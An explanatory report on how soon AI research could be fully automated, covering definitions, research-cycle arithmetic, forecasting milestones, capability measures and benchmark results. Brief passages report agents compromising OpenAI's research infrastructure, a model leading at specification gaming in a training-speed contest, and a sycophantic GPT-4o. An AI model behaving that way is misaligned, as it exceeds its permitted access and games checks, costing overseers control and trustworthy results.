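# Fully Automated AI Research: How Soon It Could Arrive and What It Would Do to the Economy

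## What it would mean to automate all AI research and development

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. It includes choosing problems, designing and running experiments, writing software, preparing data, and training and testing models. People at AI companies do this work with growing help from the AI systems they have built. AI R&D would be fully automated when AI does all of it and human researchers no longer meaningfully speed it up. From then on, each generation of AI would build the next, and progress would no longer depend on how many talented people a company can hire.

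The boundary of AI R&D is partly a matter of choice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes the design and manufacture of better chips, while *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) excludes chip design. Under the wider definition, full automation would have to include factory work. The debate mostly concerns the narrower definition, which covers the work that people at AI companies do at a computer.

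The idea is decades older than those companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an argument about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and wrote, in a line that Toner and colleagues quote, that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". This short version of the argument leaves out most of what designing a machine involves, such as experiments, hardware and failed attempts.

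In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what kind of AI would change the world most, even if it fell short of people in other respects. His answer was a system that automates all the human activities that advance science and technology, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Because AI is itself a technology, PASTA would also improve AI. Much of the current debate starts from an AI that can do only AI research. That might be enough, because it could go on to build the AI that automates the rest of science and technology.

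The thesis that some forecasters now defend has three parts:

1. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) able to do all of AI R&D could come soon, within a few years.
2. The ordinary research of AI companies would suffice to produce it, with no need for a breakthrough of a new kind.
3. Its effects would dwarf those of the chatbots and coding assistants that companies sell today.

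In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that outdoes the best human research teams as early as 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that ordinary research matters because ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the evaluation group METR, cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

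Some of these three claims could be true and others false. Ordinary research might be enough but still take thirty years. A new idea might be necessary, and someone might have it next spring. Or the agent might arrive on schedule but have modest effects for a long time because it has to wait for chips, clinical trials and building permits. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others, though people often argue as if all three must be true or false together.

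Experts also disagree about how quickly and how far AI research will be automated. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. New data may not resolve the disagreement because the two groups hold different assumptions about how AI research works.

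### One cycle of research

Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the computation a language model needs to process long documents. Such models rely on attention, which in its standard form compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Comparing each word with only a few selected earlier words might work nearly as well.

Choosing which research question to pursue takes judgement and knowledge of past results, but almost no computing power. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their jobs. They said this kind of high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to how productive a project is.

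Then the researcher designs a test, deciding how large a model to try, which ordinary model to compare it with, what text to train both on, and what result would count as success. This is still mostly thinking, but the choices commit compute and data that other experiments then cannot use.

Writing the code takes many more hours. An engineer rewrites the attention operation, builds or cleans the dataset, and looks for bugs. This work uses little compute, since most checks need only a chip or two for a few minutes.

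Running the experiment takes compute, and the only labour is monitoring it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. A test model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. One modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second finishes that in 50 minutes.

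Interpreting the result takes hardly any compute but a lot of judgement. If the model that uses less compute did as well as the ordinary one, the idea may work. But a model that small may never have made use of distant words, in which case the idea would have passed the test whether or not it works. Owen's overview of the interviews puts this step among the harder ones to automate, because it requires high reliability and deep reasoning in novel situations.

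If an idea works in small runs, the researcher tests it in a series of larger ones to see whether its advantage holds, shrinks or vanishes as the model and dataset grow. Much of the work shifts to engineers, who split a single model across many machines and find wasted memory and time.

Eventually the idea goes into a full-scale training run. For a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion tokens of text, the same rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundred million times as many as the first test. This would take 100,000 of the same chips about five weeks. Staff watch for failing machines and unstable training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work can require rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Afterwards the company trains the model further on practice tasks with automatic scoring, known as reinforcement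 learning environments. These are a different sort of data, which somebody has to make. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments.

Evaluation is the last step in the research cycle. It requires test questions the model has not seen, compute to run the model on them, and people to decide what is worth testing. Another language model often grades the answers. The weaknesses it reveals become candidates for the next research question.

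A real company runs many of these loops at once. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as recovering a training run after a fault. (O\*NET is the US database of occupations and their tasks that economists use to study automation.) Besides this core work, an AI company must raise money, hire people, and buy or rent computers.

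### From assistance to full automation

Epoch's researchers grade each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has taken it over. Because the grades apply to individual tasks, a company can be at several levels at once. The right-hand column applies the scale to the task of monitoring a training run.

| Level | Who does the work | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People; AI adds nothing | Engineers read the logs |
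| AL1 | People, with an occasional lookup | An engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| AL2 | People drive and review everything; AI speeds up parts | AI flags odd readings and the engineer works out the cause |
| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction | AI traces a crash to a faulty machine when told to look, and the engineer decides what to do |
| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; people supervise and approve | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy and signs off on restarts |
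| AL5 | AI, with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going for weeks and nobody checks |

Assisting researchers means AL1 to AL3, where each researcher works faster but the number of researchers still determines the pace. Automating most tasks means that much of the task list is at AL4 or AL5 and the rest is lower. Full automation requires AL5 on every task that matters. A company at AL4 on every task might look fully automated from outside, but its staff would still be approving outputs at human speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to the company's own work. In August 2026, its AI model, Claude, led about a quarter of that work, and none of the work was at AL5.

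Epoch AI concedes that the grades are quite subjective. The list is also limited because it describes how people do AI research now. Some tasks might disappear (automated researchers may not need a memo summarizing the key takeaways), and AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present practice. A checklist of human tasks would then not show where that progress came from.

### The last tenth of the work

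Suppose 100 researchers each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all, and AI takes over the tasks that fill 90% of those hours, doing them instantly and for free. The researchers can now spend all 4,000 hours on the remaining tasks, which used to get 400. Output rises tenfold, but further improvements in the AI's ability to do the tasks it has taken over can't raise it any more.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

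1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

With the human share of the work, *h*, at 10% and an AI ten times as fast as people, research speeds up by a factor of only about 5.3. That factor approaches a ceiling of 10 as the AI gets faster. If the human share falls to 5%, the ceiling rises to 20, and at 1% it is 100. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the ceiling by ten, as much as raising it from zero to 90%. When *h* reaches zero, human labour imposes no ceiling, and the main remaining limit is the compute that experiments need.

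Anthropic has already seen this on a small scale. As Claude produced more code, human review became the new bottleneck.

This calculation assumes that every unit of research needs the same amount of human work as before. It may need more, because freed-up engineers may be worse at choosing research directions than the few people who did it previously, and many more results will need reviewing. Both effects would keep the gain below tenfold. But a company with abundant automated engineering may also need less human judgement per result. With enough chips, it could test twenty ideas instead of debating which of them to test. Working hours are also only a rough guide to a task's importance. One of Owen's interviewees stressed that the overall effect of automation could be much greater or much smaller than the share of working hours would suggest.

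Anthropic names research taste as the last part of the work to be automated. This is the skill of choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic puts setting direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that is right, AI with no research taste could still multiply research output more than tenfold by doing the rest, though how fast people set direction would still limit progress.

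### The milestones

Full automation is hard to observe because an outsider can hardly tell whether the last human researchers still contribute anything. Forecasters have defined milestones that are easier to argue about, several of which describe a choice a company would face.

The AI Futures Project's earliest milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The milestone covers the engineering in the middle of the research cycle but not the choice of research questions.

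The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the same test to research as a whole. A company has one when it would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This falls short of full automation because people may still make the AIs more productive. Suppose the best human team produces 10 units of research a month, the AIs alone produce 20, and the AIs with people choosing their projects produce 60. The company has an SAR, but its output would fall by two-thirds if people stopped choosing the projects.

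Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, calls its milestone "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the term in 2025 for AI that can fully automate AI R&D. AI meets this milestone when no part of the job still needs a person, regardless of how it compares with a team working without AI. Of these milestones, ASARA comes closest to full automation.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), also from the AI Futures Project, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could therefore automate all white-collar work. A SAR is narrower and might, for example, be a poor lawyer. Whether automating AI research changes the whole economy or only a few companies depends largely on whether an automated researcher's skills carry over to law, medicine or management, or how quickly it could build a system skilled in those fields.

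Progress could start to speed up before AI reaches these milestones. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would probably already be making researchers substantially more productive.

### The measures

Three measures recur in arguments about how close the milestones are. The first, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could complete tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks of around three hours, about 5,400 times as long. Because the horizon measures human working time, a model may finish a three-hour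 task in minutes.

The time horizon measure has a natural unit, but METR's tasks are tidier than real research. Epoch AI observes that fine-tuning a small model is different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Lifland and colleagues go further and doubt whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Individual benchmarks stop being useful once models score near 100%, so an index has to link old, easy tests to new, hard ones. Epoch does this by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November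 2025, scored about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. Forecasters use the rate at which the best score rises, because a single score means little in isolation.

Effective compute, a measure of what goes into a model, is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times the computation, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. Research can make algorithms more efficient without any new chips, so automated researchers could speed up their own improvement this way. Forecasters like the measure because it has grown fairly smoothly, which lets them extrapolate it. They still have to decide how much effective compute would match the world's best AI researchers, and Epoch AI says one has to go on "vibes" for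 that.

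## Whether ordinary corporate research could build such an agent

The leading AI models all come from roughly the same recipe, which researchers call a paradigm. A company trains a very large Transformer to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning to reinforce behavior that scores well on practice tasks. The claim that ordinary corporate research would suffice means that companies can build an automated AI researcher by improving this paradigm at about their usual rate of invention, without first discovering a new one.

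The argument has four premises. Most AI progress is incremental. Incremental research happens on computers and its results can be checked quickly, so AI can learn to do it. The skills that AI still lacks have been improving under existing training methods. And AI companies know this job better than any other and have strong reasons to automate it.

### The case that no new paradigm is needed

In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought AI research was more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Most of it, in his view, consists of scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. His examples of the rare exceptions were the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, which saves computation by running only part of its network on each word. He did not think AI could yet invent ideas that radical, but he thought it could still advance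 itself, more slowly, without them.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), regards even new algorithms as largely "discoveries along the path of scaling". In his experience, researchers tend to find meaningful ones where they have a lot of compute.

These people have seen a great deal of AI research from the inside, but their views are not fully independent. Anthropic published much the same argument a month after Clark, including the same Edison line about inspiration and perspiration. The argument is also incomplete, because rare ideas can still be the ones that matter. If nobody had thought of the Transformer, years of enlarging and fixing its predecessors might have produced much weaker systems. The argument holds only if companies can build such an agent before the next big idea is likely to arrive, or if their ordinary research will produce that idea.

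Companies have produced major new ideas in AI before. In mid-2023, results from an OpenAI project called RLSlow convinced Pachocki that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, counts the decision to scale up reinforcement learning for o1, OpenAI's first such model, among the ideas that routine tuning does not produce. That may be right, but a company had the idea and tested it with its own staff and computers. "Ordinary" research therefore has to include an idea of that size every few years. If it doesn't, the claim that ordinary corporate research could build such an agent is much riskier.

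Clark observes that much of a researcher's day breaks down into jobs of a few hours, such as cleaning data, reading it and launching experiments. A lot of research also consists of rerunning an experiment with different settings, which software can choose. Some of these jobs can be scored immediately. For example, an AI that rewrites a kernel, the low-level code that runs an operation on a chip, can check at once whether the new version is correct and faster. Clark concedes that this makes kernels unusually suitable for AI.

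Other research has no such score. According to Interconnects, it is easy to check whether a model's prediction error has fallen or its training runs faster, but these were no longer the main limits on progress. The team that built Tülu 3, an open model, found by luck that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. No score had pointed towards this. Researchers often work this way, exploring the data, developing intuitions and committing a large training run to a hunch. The premise may be true of most of the hours spent on AI research but false for much of the value that research produces.

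The premise about missing skills rests on AI having acquired skills it once lacked. Anthropic suggests that research taste might be another such skill, like explaining jokes, reasoning about what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles. Every capability the company can measure has followed the same upward curve so far, including vaguer ones such as code quality, and newer models also do better on an early test of research judgement.

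AI researchers have an advantage over people trying to automate law or accountancy, because the job they are trying to automate is their own. They can recognise a good result, they have records of their past experiments, and they can use a half-finished system immediately. They also have a motive. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research (work on getting AI to do what people intend). He believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but stresses that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right choice for the field as a whole. Start-ups have the same aim, and Clark mentions one, Recursive Superintelligence, that had just raised $500 million for it.

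The signatories of a joint statement that Clark reprinted in his newsletter wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace. They include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The statement is decent evidence that the belief is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is true, because money and motive do not guarantee success. Developers of driverless cars had plenty of money and motive for more than a decade before their cars carried many passengers.

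### What the companies would have to add

In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, The Transcript Desk's transcript of a spring 2026 podcast interview, Pachocki said of the work remaining before AI could serve as a research assistant, "I think we have the pieces; we mostly just need to put them together." An automated researcher would need rather more than an assistant does, but both involve the same pieces.

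One is practice on long tasks. Suppose an environment gives a model two days and a fixed amount of chip time to improve a small language model's arithmetic, then tests the result. The score is objective, but it is a single number for thousands of decisions, most of which had little effect on it. Pachocki makes a similar point about mathematics, where a problem that takes a year has a clear test of success at the end, but it is unclear what to do on the first day. He therefore sees long tasks and hard-to-check tasks as largely the same problem, and in both cases the model has to learn to evaluate partial progress. Models already get some idea of what good unfinished work looks like from the text they train on. Pachocki also reported "very encouraging signs" from reinforcement learning on tasks that are harder to check, but gave no figures.

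If a model works at a constant speed, a practice attempt at an 80-hour task uses about forty times as much compute as one at a two-hour task, and may still yield only one score. Pachocki told the interviewer that OpenAI reserves a large block of compute for the methods it expects to scale best, even when the same chips could slightly speed up many smaller projects.

Researchers disagree more about memory. A project lasting months produces far more material than a model can take in at once, and a human researcher learns from it along the way. Some researchers think this ability, called continual learning, needs a new approach, and have founded companies to look for one. In the interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed, Pachocki said he was a little confused by that movement. Language models since GPT-3 have been able to learn from instructions and examples they are given, and he sees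 reinforcement learning as a way to teach them to do this more efficiently. He expected many of the improvements to come from scale and the rest from further ideas. The clearest test of the whole claim may be whether existing methods can extend this kind of learning from hours to months, which many people thought they could not do.

Tools look like an easier problem. A model acts through a harness, the software that lets it run code, open files and call other programs. Pachocki expected general harnesses to replace the ones developers now build for each field. He also wanted AI systems to use the same interfaces as staff, including the company's chat channels.

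### OpenAI's two targets

In October 2025 OpenAI set target dates for this programme. It aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, preferred setting a dated goal to arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he called "hugely overloaded".

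OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the first target by its own measurements. The announcement defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had earlier distinguished an intern from a researcher by how long the system can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. In his account, an intern can test a particular technical idea it is given, while a researcher could be told "Go improve model capability" and left to work alone.

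The intern still needs a good deal of direction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In early 2026, AI did a week's worth of experimental coding for Pachocki in a weekend, but he would not let it "design the whole thing", The Decoder reported.

The definition of the 2028 system has been less stable. When OpenAI announced the goal, The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher able to run independent projects. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that would choose its own research questions and need less human input. OpenAI now describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". A system could fit that description while people still contributed a lot to the pace of research, so OpenAI might meet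 its target without reaching full automation.

OpenAI met its first target on time using existing methods, which is some evidence that ordinary corporate research could build such an agent. But the company chose the target, defined it and judged whether it had been met, and its definition left out the skills in dispute.

### Whether the outside world sets a speed limit

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss a constraint that research might not remove. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that an agent for booking travel, for instance, can become reliable only by encountering the failures that occur in real use. The system can learn to handle unusual cases without developers writing a rule for each one, but much of that learning has to happen inside real organisations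 doing real tasks. The data then accumulate only as fast as those organisations do their ordinary work, and people may not want to be test subjects for a system that still has bugs.

He added that the consequences of errors matter separately from the supply of data. A tool that writes a research report can make a mistake without doing much harm, but an agent that shops for someone can waste their money. He thought this explained why report-writing tools were already more useful than shopping agents.

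Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, replies that skills might transfer from areas where data are easy to get. Companies could take unreliable agents, train them to notice and correct their own errors, and then apply reinforcement learning across as many domains as possible. As an illustration, ten million attempts at video games might cut the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer or machine-learning engineer from ten million to 10,000. She also doubts that reliability requires long, gradual improvement. She thinks AI lacks a couple of particular skills, noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that much of the unreliability may disappear once those skills reach human level.

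Narayanan agreed that transfer on that scale would count heavily against his view. He said he would be persuaded if, for example, a company developed an AI that could drive or plan weddings almost entirely in the laboratory, or if an agent did such a job reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell. At the time he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute without innovations would solve the reliability problem.

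Narayanan's limit is much looser for work inside an AI company than for travel agents. The company does real tasks, so a system can gain the experience he thinks necessary in-house, with employees as its test users. A small experiment that fails uses up an hour on one chip. Cotra's main worry, which depends on this, is that companies will release just enough products to keep investors interested while they direct AI mainly at AI research, and turn to the rest of the economy only once they have a far more flexible system. Narayanan considered this unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to come through deployment. His firmest prediction, though, was that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". That prediction is about slow adoption, so it could be right even if a company had automated all of its research.

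Some of the limit applies even inside an AI lab. A full-scale training run takes weeks, so both humans and AIs learn about such runs slowly. Some faults show up only once people use the model. Interconnects cites a 2025 episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, and expresses doubt that AI supervisors would catch that kind of fault. Errors inside the lab can also delay research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

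Cotra and Narayanan also agreed on what evidence they would like to see from inside the companies. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if records showed that AI systems were given broad deference, worked at the level of a team leader, handled procurement and moved significant sums of money. OpenAI's figures from September 2026 give a partial view of this kind, showing that researchers use AI heavily but still set the priorities themselves.

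### If judgement does not come from scaling

Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the judgement that people still supply. In one future it describes, more compute and data cannot give AI what separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress requires a replacement for the Transformer. The company thinks this unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed.

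However, the measured curves are a biased sample of skills. Companies improve what they can score, and skills that nobody can score tend to be missing from both the training and the charts. Rapid progress on measurable skills is therefore poor evidence of progress on the rest. Pachocki, an insider, confirms part of this, writing that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

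The best reply is that people can score judgement, at least in part. A reader commenting on the Interconnects essay proposes two ways to do this. A company could reward an AI when its research insights improve a model. It could also train AI to forecast the results of training runs before they finish.

In the earlier example, a test run takes one chip 50 minutes, so 10,000 chips would be enough to grade about 280,000 small ideas a day. A full-scale run that takes five weeks could be done only ten times a year. An AI could therefore develop excellent judgement about small experiments with almost no practice on large ones, and results from small experiments sometimes don't hold at full scale. Human researchers also get few large runs and have learned to cope, which suggests that a few examples can be enough for a learner that generalises well. It is still unclear whether AI generalises well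 enough to do the same.

The same response guesses that unassisted humans with a fixed stock of compute would need three to ten years to get from an AI that outclasses human programmers to one that outclasses human AI researchers. The main reason given is that this gap feels much smaller than the one between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and GPT-4, which took about a decade to cross. This is a reasonable intuition, but only an intuition. AI assistance would shorten the time.

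### If the current recipe runs out

AI might acquire the judgement that today's research requires and still fall short of general intelligence. Much of the work at AI companies consists of trying variations on known techniques, building reinforcement learning environments and checking whether scores improve. Automated researchers could do all of this quickly and use up the gains available from the current approach. The company would then have a Superhuman AI Researcher by the standards of today's research, but no way to get to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

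Past trends cannot rule out such a plateau, because nobody knows how far the recipe will keep working. A plateau might matter less than it seems, though. Pachocki points out that an AI does not have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, only enough of them. A company stuck on a plateau would also have extraordinarily good research tools, which it could use to look for a way past it. If human researchers found the way instead, that would show they had still been contributing something important, and that what looked like full automation had covered only one kind of research.

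### If a new paradigm has to come first

The recipe might also stop working earlier, before AI can automate research at all. Suppose AI becomes less useful as work shifts from routine engineering to tasks that need ingenuity, and that making AI ingenious is one of those tasks. Companies could then automate nearly all of their engineering and still be stuck on the research needed to make AI ingenious. Automation is often uneven. Modern technology has made clocks very cheap to produce, for example, but has done little to lower the cost of haircuts.

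Belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts, is a good test case. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982, but a 1960s mainframe could have run it, so it is hard to see how a crowd of automated programmers would have brought it forward. However, Robert Gallager had published the same method in 1962 as a way of correcting errors in transmitted messages, and Radford Neal recognised the match only in 1996. Someone with a probability problem in 1965 could have found the answer by having a machine search the whole literature for it. Some discoveries therefore come from connecting ideas already in print, which AI could do at great scale. Nobody knows how many future paradigms are already in print.

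Other breakthroughs look like engineering until they succeed. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined self-play, tree search and a type of neural network suited to images, all of which earlier game-playing programs had used. If new paradigms often begin as combinations like this, making experiments easier to run should bring them sooner, because researchers could try long shots that nobody would now assign an engineer to for a month.

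How much sooner depends on how much of the time is spent building and testing ideas rather than waiting for someone to have them. Suppose the next paradigm is twenty years away at the present pace, with eighteen years of building and testing and two of waiting. If AI makes the building and testing ten times as fast, the total falls to under four years. With the proportions reversed, it falls only to about eighteen. Both estimates would be longer if the tests had to be large, because limited compute would slow them down. No one has measured the proportions, and they probably differ from one breakthrough to the next.

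People who expect no barrier often point out that experts have repeatedly named something language models could never do without a new paradigm, and that language models have then done it a year or two later. This record is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim of this sort, but it does not establish that current methods will produce an automated researcher, let alone within two or three years. The disagreement also affects how to forecast the date. If current methods are sufficient, trends in benchmark scores help predict it. If a new paradigm has to come first, it would be better to forecast from how often past research effort has produced one, though there have been too few cases to give more than a very wide range.

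## How today's systems perform on AI research tasks

Tests of AI on AI research differ mainly in how much of the research cycle they leave to the AI. In the narrowest tests, people supply the goal, the starting code and the scoring rule, and the AI only has to improve the score. Broader tests let it decide which experiments to run, and a few require it to turn a research question into a finished paper. AI already beats skilled people on the narrowest tests. It has recently caught up with them at choosing experiments when there is a clear score to guide the choice, but it still mostly fails to produce a good paper by itself.

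### Reaching a goal that someone else has set

METR has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models' time horizons. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

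The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. It had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The human times for the longest tasks are also often guesses rather than measurements. According to Anthropic, METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

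Writing longer tasks may not fix this. Cotra points out that a test of a hundred school arithmetic questions is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each, and that many projects lasting months may also be bundles of shorter jobs. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months.

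A test by Anthropic leaves more room for scores to rise. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged about 52x. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. At these speedups, a training run that took 52 minutes would take 13 minutes with the researcher's code and about one minute with Mythos Preview's.

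The 52x figure depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contained, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. But in under a year, models given the same code went from roughly matching a day of skilled human work to far surpassing it. The test does not show how far a person would get in a month.

Code from a public contest has less waste for an AI to remove. In one contest, entrants train a network as fast as possible to recognise the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy, and the record stood at 1.98 seconds on one chip. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat that record, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. According to the title, Fable 5 also led at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

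In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* compared progress on seven long-running optimisation problems, including CIFAR-10 training and chess programs, and found no clear acceleration.

Agents do less well when the fixed goal requires many steps. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Clark's newsletter, describes PostTrainBench, which asks an agent to improve a raw language model's score on a benchmark in ten hours, using a single H100, a widely used AI chip. The agent has to find the data, choose a training method and build everything from scratch. Agents could do this, but not as well as people.

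### Choosing the next experiment

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took the session off course. It then showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

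This sample favours the AI because it consists entirely of moments when a person chose badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time. If a tenth of the decisions in a session were detours, a model that did better on 64% of detours and 20% of strong decisions would have the better idea about 24% of the time. It would have the better idea more than half the time only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all decisions.

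Strong human moves are also an unfair sample, since it is hard to improve on a step that worked. So neither percentage measures how AI judgement compares with human judgement in general. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models were tested on the same moments, although with 129 moments, each figure could be off by about eight points.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts under equal conditions. Either a model or an expert acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The same AI programmer, Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code, and it is not told whether the Researcher is human. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. The eight tasks cover topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one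 H100. The study recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The study's main measure, the compute multiplier, is the expert's computing time divided by the model's at the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours of computing time to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously between tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

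The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. A model's final score relative to the expert's, regardless of how quickly the model reached it, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold if scores climb quickly early in a run and slowly later, because a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours before. The three-month figure is the right one for estimating how much compute AI could save, but it greatly overstates how fast the finished work is improving.

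Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the work was by having an AI with web access compare 540 of the models' submissions with the research literature. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined known components and a few changed a component, but none contained a newly invented one. About 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs didn't either. The human experts also invented nothing by the same analysis, with 72% of their submissions combining existing components, 20% tuning a recipe and 8% modifying something. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent a new component.

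People handled random variation better than Claude Fable 5.1 did. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

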